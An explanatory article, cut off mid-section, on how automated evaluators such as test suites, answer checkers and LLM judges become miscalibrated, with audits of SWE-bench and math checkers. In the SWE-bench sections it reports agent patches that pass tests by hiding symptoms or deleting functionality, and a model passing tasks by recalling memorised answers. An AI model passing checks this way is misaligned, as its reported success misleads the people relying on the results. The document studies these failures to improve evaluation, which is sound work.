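# Detecting miscalibrated automated evaluators and the errors they spread

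## What an automated evaluator measures and how it can be miscalibrated

An automated evaluator is a program or model that judges work without a person deciding each case. Software firms use evaluators to decide whether a change to a program may go into use, schools use them to mark quizzes and essays, public agencies use them to select benefit claims for questioning, and AI developers use them to compare language models or to reward a model during training. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, names scale and consistency as the main attractions. But consistency also means that an evaluator that mistakes one kind of poor work for good will do so every time that kind of work turns up.

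An evaluator is miscalibrated when there is a lasting gap between what people take its scores or verdicts to mean and how good the work is. For example, a marking program is miscalibrated if it gives long essays too much credit week after week, rather than in a single mistaken mark. The miscalibration is worse if teachers read its marks as a measure of how well students argue.

### Three kinds of evaluator

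A test suite is a fixed set of executable checks that a piece of software must pass. Suppose an online shop has a function that applies discount codes. One check runs the function on a £50 basket with a £5 code and confirms that the total is £45. If no check enters the same code twice, the suite will pass a version that lets a customer enter the code ten times and pay nothing.

A rule set applies explicit conditions mechanically to each case. A simple example is a maths quiz that compares what a pupil types with an answer key. If the key contains "0.5", a pupil who types "1/2" loses the mark, while a classmate who guessed "0.5" gets it.

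A judge is a language model prompted or trained to grade or compare work. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) describes a chatbot that answers students' questions about policy. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 judged the answers, scoring them from 0 to 2 on the same marking scheme that human raters used. Its average score for correctness was 1.442, higher than the human raters' average of 1.240.

The kind of evaluator people choose depends mostly on the task. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Consensus* that multiple-choice questions have answer keys and coding problems have tests, but a task with many acceptable answers, such as giving a student feedback on a faulty program, has neither. People use judges for these tasks.

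All three measure a stand-in for what people want. The shop wants discount codes that work for its customers, but the suite measures what the function does on the inputs somebody thought to write down. The quiz measures whether characters match. *Evaluation Validity in Information Retrieval* (Thomas, Craswell and colleagues, 2026) calls the quality people want actual effectiveness and the quality measured apparent effectiveness, and describes a case where the difference misled careful people. Hyperlinks between pages help web search a great deal, but several teams concluded that they did not help, or made results worse, in early rounds of the Web Track at TREC, a long-running series of shared tests for search systems. The test tasks and the criteria for a relevant page did not resemble what people do on the web.

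Deciding to automate an evaluation can widen the gap between what it measures and what it is meant to measure, even before the evaluator is built, because automation favours whatever a machine can score easily. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns of this pull towards proxy measures and asks for automated scores to be checked against human judgement on a representative sample.

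Sometimes an evaluator's proxy measures the wrong thing. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a judge meant to count the falsehoods asserted by a group of cooperating AI agents. The judge counted any statement incompatible with the facts, so it penalized agents that correctly reported a teammate's error. The same fault appeared when the labels of three capable judges were scored the same way, so a better model would not have helped.

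### Two kinds of mistake

If each piece of work is either good or poor, and each verdict is either accept or reject, an evaluator can make two kinds of error: a false accept, where it approves poor work, and a false reject, where it turns down good work. To establish whether the work is good or poor, people usually rely on a reference judgement, which is the human verdict they check the evaluator against.

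Two rates describe how often the evaluator makes these mistakes. Sensitivity is the share of good work that it accepts, and specificity is the share of poor work that it rejects. Both can be estimated by counting cases in a calibration set, where each case has a human label and an evaluator verdict. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates them this way, using human preferences between two chatbot answers as the reference.

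The two rates can differ a lot within one evaluator. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against lists of ten points. The answers were constructed so that the correct verdict on every point was known in advance. Nearly all of the model's errors were in crediting missing points, which it did 10.4% of the time. It overlooked present points 0.1% of the time, so its sensitivity was 99.9% and its specificity 89.6%.

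A third quantity, the base rate, is the true share of good work among everything evaluated. It describes the work rather than the evaluator, but it affects overall accuracy, so a bad evaluator can still have high accuracy. Jain and colleagues had 14 language models judge feedback on 366 faulty student programs, and found sensitivity mostly above 96% and specificity mostly below 25%. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was bad. A judge with 96% sensitivity and 25% specificity would therefore agree with the human experts on about 91% of items, while one that approved everything would agree on 92.5%.

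Youden's J is a single number that avoids this trap:

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

The evaluator that approves everything has sensitivity 1 and specificity 0, so its J is zero, the same as a coin toss. A J of zero means the verdict carries no information about the work, a J of 1 means the evaluator makes no mistakes, and a negative J means that reversing every verdict would give better results. The judge at Jain and colleagues' limits has a J of 0.21. In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) recommend J for choosing between judges because sensitivity and specificity are each calculated within one class of work, so they don't change when the mix of good and poor work does.

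Two evaluators with the same J can err in opposite directions, one passing faulty code and the other blocking sound code. These errors are rarely equally harmful, so the two rates are worth reporting alongside J.

### One evaluator, two pools of work

Write θ for the base rate, q1 for sensitivity and q0 for specificity. Accepted work comes from two places. Good work makes up a share θ of the pool, and the evaluator accepts a fraction q1 of it. Poor work makes up the remaining 1−θ, and the evaluator wrongly accepts a fraction 1−q0 of that. Adding the two gives the acceptance rate p, in the form that Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, uses:

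p = θ·q1 + (1−θ)(1−q0)

An evaluator with sensitivity 0.95 and specificity 0.70 might judge 1,000 pieces of work. At a base rate of 60%, it accepts 570 of the 600 good pieces and 120 of the 400 poor ones, so 83% of its 690 acceptances are good. The same evaluator might then judge 1,000 pieces from a weaker source, with a base rate of 20%.

| Base rate | Good work accepted | Poor work accepted | All acceptances | Good among acceptances |
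|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 570 | 120 | 690 | 83% |
| 20% | 190 | 240 | 430 | 44% |

Although the evaluator has not changed, work that passes is now slightly more likely to be poor than good, whereas before it was probably good. Something like this could happen to a company that wrote its test suite for experienced programmers and then used it on code from a weak model. Rejections have become more reliable, with poor work making up 90% of rejected pieces in the first pool (280 of 310) and 98% in the second (560 of 570).

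The formula also implies that the evaluator understates differences between pools. The true gap here is 40 percentage points, but the acceptance rates, 69% and 43%, differ by only 26, which is 40 times this evaluator's J of 0.65. Collot and colleagues derive the general rule that an evaluator multiplies every true difference by J. With a J of 0.21, a real improvement of ten points would show up as about two.

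A flawed evaluator's raw pass rate is an unbiased estimate of the base rate at one particular base rate, where its false accepts and false rejects are equal in number. Fiedler's conclusion that the raw pass rate is unbiased only for a perfect judge is therefore very slightly too strong. For the evaluator here, that point is about 86%. The pass rate is too low when the base rate is above that point and too high when it is below, and the pass rate alone doesn't show which is the case. Given good estimates of q1 and q0, one can correct a raw pass rate by solving the formula for θ.

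The example assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same when the evaluator moves to a new pool, which may not hold. When Fiedler had the model Mistral Large grade answers to biology questions, its J was 0.38 on answers from one language model and 0.09 on answers from another, and the interval around the lower figure included zero. Some kinds of poor work are harder to catch than others. The 44% in the table accounts only for a change in proportions, but a weaker source might also make different mistakes.

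### Two meanings of "calibrated"

In the strict sense, an evaluator is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the outcomes occur. If it gives each of a hundred essays an 80% chance of being good, about 80 of them should be good. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) illustrates this with a borrowed explanation of forecasts from Britain's Met Office: over a long run of days with an 80% forecast of rain, it should rain on about 80% of them.

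Judges often fail this test. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues, 2026) applies it to verdicts, so verdicts given with a confidence of 0.8 should be right 80% of the time. The study had seven open-weight models grade students' science answers, and collected confidence both by asking each model and by reading the probability it assigned to its own "yes" or "no". Across both methods, 86% of the confidence values were above 0.8, but average accuracy ranged from about 70% to 78%, depending on the dataset and model size.

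In the wider sense, an evaluator is calibrated when a pass means what its users take it to mean, even if it never outputs a probability. For example, if the shop's managers believe that passing changes are safe to release, and those changes are in fact safe, the test suite is calibrated.

An evaluator can be calibrated in the strict sense and still fail in the wider sense. Take the pool of 1,000 pieces with a base rate of 60%, and an evaluator that gives every piece a 60% chance of being good without reading any of them. Its probabilities are perfectly calibrated. But if users pass anything above 50%, all 1,000 pieces pass, J is zero, and anyone who reads a pass as a sign of quality is wrong about 400 of them. *On Individual Risk* (2014) gives a similar example, a weather forecaster who announces a 50% chance of rain every day in a place where it rains every other day. *A Unifying Perspective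 on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) observes that calibrated predictions give the number of events to expect but not which ones. That number may be enough for planning how many essays will need rewriting, but a pupil waiting for a mark needs to know whether their own essay is good.

Conversely, a judge's stated probabilities can be badly wrong even though its users interpret its verdicts correctly. Suppose a judge reports 99% certainty for everything it passes, but only 83% of those items are good. The staff who use it may not be misled, because they have ignored the percentage for years and know from spot checks that about five in six passed items are good.

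That second kind of calibration is fragile because it depends partly on what users expect a pass to mean. If the same judge, unchanged, grades the pool with a base rate of 20%, the staff will still expect five in six passes to be good, but fewer than half will be. A stated probability would also become wrong unless somebody adjusted it for the new base rate.

### Reliability, validity and the errors that repeat

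An evaluator is reliable if it gives the same verdict when rerun, and valid if its verdicts track the quality it is meant to measure. An evaluator whose verdicts are random cannot be valid in any single case, but a perfectly repeatable one may still be measuring the wrong thing.

A bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too high is completely reliable, but whether it is valid depends on how the reading is used. It is as good as a perfect scale for finding out who in the family is heaviest, or whether someone has lost weight since March. But if it is used to check suitcases against an airline's 23-kilogram limit, it will reject bags that weigh 22. Similarly, a judge that adds the same bonus to every answer can still be used to rank answers, but it can pass answers that should fail when there is a pass mark.

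A miscalibrated scale is at least easy to correct. The JCGM, the joint committee that maintains the international vocabulary of measurement, defines systematic error as the part of measurement error that "in replicate measurements remains constant or varies in a predictable ...", and notes that a correction can compensate for it once it is known. It defines random error as the part that varies unpredictably. Averaging many readings reduces random error but not systematic error. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) similarly notes that repeated trials reduce the variation between runs of a language model judge, but that bias needs a different remedy.

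*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) shows how far an evaluator's reliability can exceed its validity. Two small, older judges each scored 300 answers three times on a scale from 0 to 100. LLaMA-3-8B gave the same score all three times on 97.3% of answers, and Qwen2.5-7B did so on 92.3%. Their correlations with the average score of nine human raters were 0.275 and 0.340, where 1 would be perfect agreement in ranking and spacing. The correlations may be low partly because the answers came from a tiny version of GPT-2, which probably wrote few good ones, and correlations shrink when answers are similar in quality. But that does not explain why LLaMA-3-8B scored answers 23 points higher than the human raters on average.

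Stronger judges can also be reliable but biased. Of the 21 judges in *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), two had a test-retest reliability above 0.95 but clearly favoured answers based on the order in which they were presented. A judge that always picked the first answer would have perfect test-retest reliability, because it would make the same choice each time.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, tested validity directly by editing the work and checking whether the verdict changed. Seven judges assessed whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. Some edits altered only formatting, tone or word order, which should not affect the verdict. Others made the claim broader or more certain, as human annotators confirmed, and should have changed it. With the judges' cut-offs set so that they were at least 90% stable under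 harmless edits, verdicts held in 94.5% of those cases but changed in only 31.9% of the cases where they should have. Deleting a hedge from a claim changed the verdict about one time in five. Chen and colleagues compare this to a thermometer stuck at one reading, which is unaffected by irrelevant disturbances because it never changes.

A statistic described as a measure of reliability may have little to do with the evaluator. Zhu computed a standard coefficient of internal consistency, which has a maximum of 1, on Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts and got 0.5223. Error-free verdicts on the same answers gave 0.5231. The coefficient mostly reflected how the set of answers was built, so a team using it to grade the judge would have given the same 0.52 to a judge that made no errors.

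The other hard case is a grader who is right on average but wrong on every unusual essay. Suppose 90 of 100 essays are conventional and get one mark too many, while the other ten take an odd approach and get nine marks too few. The errors sum to zero, so on a summary sheet the grader looks unbiased, with a bit of scatter that might be put down to chance. But the grader would take the same nine marks off the same ten essays if they were marked again. The error is systematic because it is tied to a property of the work. A single correction to all the marks won't remove it, so someone has to find that property.

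Matching averages are therefore weak evidence that a judge agrees with human raters. In *Unjamming Deferrals*, the judge and the human raters also scored whether each answer rested on the source text, and their averages were close, at 1.667 and 1.632. But their agreement on individual answers, corrected for chance, was only moderate. Zhu's checklists are more useful because each error can be traced to a specific line. Of the 85 wrong verdicts, 25 fell on just five of the 130 checklist lines, so a team could identify those five and rewrite them.

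## Why work that passes its tests can still be poor

A test suite run twice on the same code nearly always gives the same result, so its weakness is validity rather than reliability. Most of the evidence of this weakness comes from SWE-bench, a collection of programming tasks for AI coding agents, and its successors. The tasks, tests and many of the agents' answers are public, so other researchers can regrade the answers.

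### What a test suite can certify

Each SWE-bench task comes from the history of a real open-source project. Someone reported a problem (an issue), and a developer fixed it with a code change (a patch) and supplied tests. The developer's patch is the reference solution. An agent receives the issue and the code from before the fix, but not the tests. Its patch must pass the tests that failed before the developer's fix and passed afterwards, as well as tests that passed both times, which check that the patch hasn't broken something that used to work.

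In 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, 500 of these tasks that software engineers had screened for unfair tests and vague descriptions. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* states the assumption behind the scoring, which is that if the first group of tests passes, "this means the edit solves the issue".

Passing the tests shows only that the program gave the expected results on the tested inputs. The issue usually requires more, as with the online shop's discount codes.

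The reference solution does more than the issue requires and more than the tests check. It includes choices the developer could have made differently, like the name of a new function or the wording of an error message, and sometimes fixes for problems that the issue doesn't mention. Since the developer wrote the tests for that solution, they check for some of those choices.

People who build collections of coding tasks usually check only that the reference solution passes the tests and the original code fails. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* that this shows a pass is possible, but not that every correct patch will pass or that only correct ones will. A test suite produces false accepts when it checks less than the issue requires and false rejects when it checks for things the issue doesn't require, and the same suite can do both.

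### Tests that check too little

One SWE-bench task concerns how Django, a web framework, hands a database password to another program. The password has to be text, so the reference solution converts it. The test uses the password "secret", which is already text, so a patch that leaves out the conversion can still pass. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found 25 patches that did so.

A patch can also pass by hiding the symptom. In one mode, the mathematics library sympy raised an error about imaginary coordinates when there weren't any. An agent's patch switched off the check in that mode. The false error stopped and the tests passed, but the library would now accept imaginary coordinates, which it is supposed to reject. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) describe this case in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* They also found that SWE-bench misses useful existing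 tests because it runs only the test files that the developer changed for the fix. When they ran each project's whole test suite on 877 patches that had passed, 68 (7.8%) failed.

SWE-bench Pro, a newer and harder benchmark built in the same way, has a more extreme case. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that the tests for one new cache, a store that keeps data for quick reuse, covered only how it handled errors, so a cache that never stored or returned anything would have passed.

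Tests outside benchmarks may also have little to do with the fixes they accompany. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined patches that AI agents wrote to make software faster and that projects had merged into their code. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with the patch also passed on the old code. Such tests have a Youden's J of zero for detecting whether the patch made anything faster.

Errors can occur even after the tests have run. SWE-bench uses a short program to read the test results from a log. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that this program misread entries spread over two lines, treating a comment as the name of a test. Repairing the program exposed 64 wrong patches that had counted as passes in SWE-bench Lite, which has 300 tasks, and 79 in SWE-bench Verified.

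### What stronger tests have done to scores

Researchers in automated program repair ran into weak tests long before today's coding agents. Systems such as GenProg generated variants of a faulty program and accepted those that passed its tests. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) re-examined the patches reported for three such systems. Most of the patches failed even the tests meant to select them, and had been accepted because of errors in the evaluation scripts. The overwhelming majority of the accepted patches were wrong and only deleted functionality. Deleting a feature that crashes gets rid of the crash, and the patch can pass if no test needs the feature to work.

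Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a system that could only delete functionality. It produced at least as many passing patches as the three systems, and more correct ones.

*Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes another early study that kept a separate set of tests for the final evaluation. The study found that novice programmers' patches also overfitted, meaning they suited the tests used to build them better than they suited the task.

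One remedy is to add tests. UTBoost used GPT-4o to write new ones, ran them on both the reference solution and the agents' patches, and had two researchers examine each disagreement. These checks and the repairs to the log reader exposed 345 wrong patches across SWE-bench Lite and SWE-bench Verified, and changed the rank of about a quarter of the entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard.

SWE-ABS, a later method from some of the same researchers, found far more. It had GPT-5 write tests for each task, then add tests for relevant lines of code that no test had run yet. It then generated subtly wrong versions of the reference solution that still passed, and wrote tests to catch them, a form of mutation testing. The first set of tests exposed at least one bad pass in 190 of the 500 tasks. Adding tests for the missing lines, which can run code without checking what it does, raised this only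 to 198, while adding tests to catch the wrong versions raised it to 251.

Yu and colleagues retested 11,041 passing patches from the top 30 agents on the leaderboard, and the new tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.8%). The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth. Scores on a sample of SWE-bench Pro tasks fell by a similar amount, so harder tasks don't necessarily come with better tests. *TestJack* (2026) audits both benchmarks and newer ones such as DeepSWE.

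Some of those 2,184 patches may be correct, because a test written with the reference solution in view can check for incidental details of that solution. Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks, found 53 where their own new tests did this, and corrected those tests. But it is often hard to tell whether a patch that behaves differently from the reference is wrong. Wang and colleagues used a language model to write tests that would distinguish patches from the reference, and succeeded for 260 of their 877 patches. They inspected 77 of those by hand and judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct. They couldn't decide about the other 51.

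Their own estimate, which assumes the other cases were similar to those clear ones, is that about 11% of passing patches are wrong. Zhang and colleagues got 26% for a small model's patches on a different set of tasks. They counted a patch as wrong only if two language models classified it as wrong and a script showed that it had changed behaviour that the original code and the reference solution shared. The figures aren't directly comparable because the agents, tasks and rules all differ, but all of them are large enough to matter when two agents on a leaderboard are a point or two apart.

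### What maintainers made of passing patches

Even a test suite that caught every functional fault would miss other qualities that matter in a project, such as whether the code is readable and follows the project's conventions. In March 2026, Parker Whitfill and three colleagues at METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, published a study that used the judgement of a project's own maintainers as the reference. Maintainers look after an open-source project and decide which patches to merge.

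METR recruited four maintainers from three of the twelve projects in SWE-bench Verified. Two work on scikit-learn, a machine learning library, one on the documentation tool Sphinx, and one on the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches, covering 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The patches came from OpenAI's GPT-5 and four Anthropic models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (mid-2024) to Claude 4.5 Sonnet (September 2025). All but 31 had passed the SWE-bench tests.

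For each patch, the maintainers either accepted it or asked for changes, gave their main reason, and estimated how close it was to something they would merge. METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written it. The maintainers worked on GitHub, much as they normally would, but they couldn't run the project's automatic checks because the code was an old version, so METR told them that the patches had passed a set of tests. It also asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents.

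Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR took this as the best score anyone could expect and divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A model with 34% of its patches accepted therefore gets an adjusted score of 50%.

After this adjustment, the models scored on average 24.2 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the tests (standard error 2.7). Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. Together, the two gaps imply that the models solved about 58% of tasks according to the tests but only 23% according to the maintainers, or 33% after adjustment. So the maintainers rejected about six in ten passing AI patches, compared with about three in ten human ones. METR says that roughly half of the passing patches would not be merged, even allowing for noise in the reviews.

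The adjustment is a simple correction of a raw pass rate. It treats the maintainers as an evaluator with a sensitivity of 0.68 and a specificity of 1, so if they also accept some poor patches, the true share of acceptable AI patches is even lower. It also relies on only 47 patches, a sample compatible with a true acceptance rate of about 54% to 80%, which would put the gap between about 16 and 29 points. METR's standard error does not include this uncertainty.

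METR repeated the analysis, counting a patch as a success if the maintainers put it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable, a standard that about 85% of the human patches met. The results were very similar, so fussiness about finishing touches doesn't explain the gap. Every project had a gap, from 18.3 points in scikit-learn to 43.1 in pytest, although pytest's only reviewer may just have been strict.

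The maintainers could give three main reasons for rejecting a patch: it didn't properly fix the issue, it broke other code, or the code was of poor quality. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, a news report on the study, stresses that many of the rejections were for functional errors rather than style. Better tests could have caught those errors, but not most of the quality problems, which made up a larger share of the faults in the later models' patches. Claude 4 Opus had barely more patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more that failed only on quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Anthropic models.

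METR does not present this as a limit on what the agents could do. Each agent had one attempt and no chance to revise its patch after feedback, whereas human developers usually revise theirs in response to reviewers. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. It also lists weaknesses in the study, including that it covered only part of one benchmark and that the maintainers may have recognized some of the human patches. The gap seemed to widen over time, but that result was no longer statistically significant when METR included only models that were the best available at their release. Models have improved a great deal since September 2025, so the 24-point gap shouldn't be taken as an estimate for current ones.

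A maintainer's approval does not guarantee that a patch is good either. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 patches from AI agents after projects had merged them. The odds that an agent's patch would need a follow-up fix were 1.62 times those for human patches in the same projects, and little distinguished the patches that would need one at the time they were merged.

### Tests that demand details nobody asked for

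METR mostly studied poor patches that pass. In 2026, OpenAI published two audits that looked mainly for the opposite fault, good patches that fail. In February, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported on 138 tasks that its model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked anything they flagged. The review found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%).

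In 49 of those tasks, a fix could pass the tests only if it matched details of how the developer had written theirs. One issue was a request for pylint, a tool that analyses Python code, to use type hints in the diagrams it draws. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the issue. A patch that draws correct diagrams but has no function with that name fails at the import, before any diagram is checked.

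Another 26 tasks had tests for behaviour that the description left out. For example, a developer fixed three sympy issues with one patch, and the benchmark's makers included the tests for all three but the description of only one. Agents often fixed the described issue but failed the tests for the other two. The remaining seven tasks had miscellaneous faults.

An agent can pass a test if it has seen the answer before. GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One requires a parameter named `edit_only`, which the description doesn't ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from a later version of Django. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

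By July it had withdrawn that recommendation. The best score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of those tasks. An automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated each one by running the tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. This process flagged 200 tasks as broken, 27.4% of the benchmark. Five engineers also reviewed each suspicious task, and their reviews found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. Both figures could be too low because neither review covered the 445 tasks the filter let through.

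OpenAI sorted the faults into four categories:

- Overly strict tests insist on a particular implementation, as in the pylint task.
- Underspecified prompts leave out something that the tests require and that an agent couldn't reasonably work out. In one task, agents reported an application's name as "Sample.app", following the instructions, but the test expected "Sample".
- Low-coverage tests let incomplete work pass, as with the cache that stored nothing.
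- Misleading prompts point to the wrong behaviour. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives the example of a task that asked for one space where the test expected two.

Only low coverage inflates scores. The other three penalize agents for correct work, or for doing what the description told them to do.

Other audits of SWE-bench Pro agree fairly well with OpenAI's. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reviewed the whole set and judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable as written. Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks, but about half of those changes dealt with the grading software and its environment. Excluding those and a few miscellaneous changes leaves 212 tasks, or 29%. In 141 of those 212, the tests required something that the description didn't state.

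Dan and colleagues checked each repair by having an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution write a patch from the new description alone. The repair counted only if that patch passed. In the "Sample.app" task, no agent had succeeded before the repair, but all five systems in the comparison succeeded once the description included an instruction to drop the ending.

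### Why METR and OpenAI found such different rates

METR had assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests. To check this, it had maintainers review the 31 failing patches, which covered 27 issues. It found only one issue (3.7%) where a valid patch had failed the tests, whereas OpenAI found 59.4% of tasks in the same benchmark faulty.

The difference arises mainly because OpenAI looked only at tasks that a capable model kept failing. Suppose that 80 of 500 tasks have tests that no agent can pass without knowing the reference solution. An agent that solves half of the other 420 fails 290 tasks in total, 28% of them because of the tests. A stronger agent that solves 95% of the 420 fails only 101, 79% of them because of the tests. The same 80 tasks make up a larger share of the stronger agent's failures because it fails fewer of the others.

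Zhang and colleagues found this pattern in SWE-Gym, a collection of tasks whose tests provide the reward for training coding agents. Two language models searched the tests for unfair requirements and had to support each finding by writing a reasonable patch that the tests rejected. Of the tasks that a small model never solved in eight attempts, 74% had tests that rejected correct patches, compared with 20% of the tasks it sometimes solved. Labels that human annotators gave the tasks in an earlier study show a similar gap, 61% against 21%.

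They also repaired some of the tasks by adding the missing requirement to the description. The small model then solved those tasks about two more times in eight attempts, on average, while its results on unchanged tasks stayed the same. In one case, adding a single sentence took it from zero successes to seven, because it was already capable of solving the task but hadn't been told about a requirement that the tests checked.

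METR and OpenAI also counted different things. OpenAI counted tasks whose tests could reject a correct patch, while METR counted good patches that the tests had actually rejected. If an older model's patch fails an unfair test, the patch may well be wrong anyway, so METR would find no false reject even though the task is faulty.

METR's 3.7% is also uncertain. The 31 patches came from a pilot and a later check, not a random sample, and even a random sample of 27 issues would be compatible with a true rate as high as 19%. This could weaken METR's main result but not overturn it. If the maintainers would have accepted as many as one in five of all the failing patches, the adjusted gap would shrink from 24 points to about 12.

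SWE-ABS scored agents after adding tests. Added tests can turn a pass into a fail, but never a fail into a pass. The leading agent's score of 62.2% therefore excludes many incorrect patches that the original tests accepted, but still counts as failures any correct patches that they rejected.

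## How a rule set applies one wrong assumption to every case

A test suite runs the work it judges, but a rule set only reads a piece of information from each case, such as a typed answer or a year's income, and compares it with another. Both the reading and the comparison depend on assumptions that don't fit every case.

### From a written answer to a verdict

AI developers use rule sets called answer checkers to mark language models' answers to maths problems, both in benchmarks and in training. Suppose a problem asks for the probability that a fair coin lands heads. The answer key contains "0.5", and a model answers "1/2".

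The checker first has to extract the answer from the response. Some checkers look for a box, formatting that models learn to put around a final answer, and others might take the last number in the text. Both methods assume the answer is where the checker looks. If the response ends "so the answer is 1/2" without a box, a checker that needs a box finds no answer to grade. If it ends "1/2, because a coin has 2 sides", a checker that takes the last number grades "2" instead of "1/2".

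Next, the checker normalises what it extracted, which means rewriting it in a standard form. It might delete spaces, replace one way of typing a fraction with another, or drop units. This step assumes that nothing it deletes matters. Dropping units lets "0.5 m" match a key of "0.5", but it also lets "0.5 cm" match a key of "0.5 m".

Finally, the checker compares the result with the key. A text comparison rejects "1/2" when the key is "0.5", while a numerical comparison divides 1 by 2 and accepts it. Some checkers also use algebra software to test whether two formulas are equal. Each method relies on one meaning of "the same answer", but the right meaning depends on the question. If the problem had been to write 0.5 as a fraction in its lowest terms, a numerical comparison would wrongly accept both "2/4" and "0.5".

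### What audits of answer checkers found

In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote 4,990 correct answers in ways that could not change their meaning, such as turning a fraction into a decimal or adding a full stop. Any checker that rejected a rewrite was therefore wrong, and nobody had to judge individual cases.

Xin tested four configurations of widely used checkers. Two are settings of the Math-Verify library. The default reads LaTeX (a markup language for formulas), and the other reads only plain expressions. The remaining two configurations are a normaliser that compares answers as text, and a cascade that tries text, then numbers, then algebra. Xin scored each configuration only on the kinds of rewrite it is supposed to handle. The last column of the table gives the scores on all 31,266 rewrites, calculated from Xin's counts.

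| Configuration | Accepted, of the kinds it claims to handle | Accepted, of all rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Text normaliser | 95.2% | 87% |
| Cascade | 87.3% | 87% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX | 79.9% | 80% |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions | 53.8% | 42% |

The text normaliser loses its lead in the last column because it rejects every rewritten set and every unreduced fraction, neither of which it is meant to handle. The cascade never rejected a correct rewrite, but it returned no verdict on 12.7% of them. A training program that treats "no verdict" as "wrong" would still penalize those answers.

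Two of the configurations failed on some rewrites between fractions and decimals, such as "1/2" and "0.5". The text normaliser rejected 25.4% of them, and the plain-expression setting rejected 19.1%. But most of Math-Verify's failures were unrelated to mathematics, and spacing and punctuation accounted for 93.0% of those in the default setting. For example, both Math-Verify settings accepted one half written as a standard LaTeX fraction but rejected it when a full stop followed.

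These percentages are useful for comparing checkers, but they don't predict how often a checker will be wrong in use. About half of Xin's rewrites changed only spacing or punctuation, and real answers won't contain those variations in the same proportion.

In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) studied real answers. They had a small language model write four responses to each of more than 250,000 maths problems and marked them with Prime Verifier, another widely used checker. It rejected 226,000 responses that did contain a boxed answer. Two other language models reassessed these, and both approved 87,000 of them (38.5%), which Xu and colleagues counted as correct. They checked 200 of the 87,000 by hand and found only one wrong. The hand check did not cover correct responses that either model failed to recognize, so the true figure could be higher.

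The 38.5% is the share of the checker's rejections that were mistaken, not the share of correct answers it rejected. The model wrote about a million responses. If the checker correctly accepted nearly all of the others, it rejected roughly 10% of the correct answers. That fits the results of a survey of 58 studies. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reports that rule-based checkers have an average sensitivity of 0.86 to 0.93 on mathematics, and that at least 99% of the answers they accept are correct. On general science questions, sensitivity falls to between 0.35 and 0.58.

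Xu and colleagues also used a language model to sort the reasons the checker had rejected correct answers into seven broad categories. The most common cause was a key or response that contained words as well as symbols. Next came formatting, including missing spaces, and then differences in notation, as when the key gives an interval, "(3, 5)", and the response an inequality, "3 < x < 5". The errors were unevenly spread across the collections the problems came from. In one of them, CN_K12, more than half of the rejections were mistaken.

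Xin's results suggest that punctuation is the main cause of errors, and Xu and colleagues' results suggest that language is, but they tested different checkers, and Xin's rewrites were mostly typographical. A team deciding what to fix first would do better to count the mistakes its checker makes on its own models' answers. A checker that rejects good answers distorts scores, and during training it also slows learning.

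### An off-by-one answer that passes

A checker that compares numbers needs some tolerance, or it would reject 3.1416 for π. The cascade in Xin's audit accepts an answer a if it is within one part in ten thousand of the key k:

|a − k| ≤ 0.0001 × |k|

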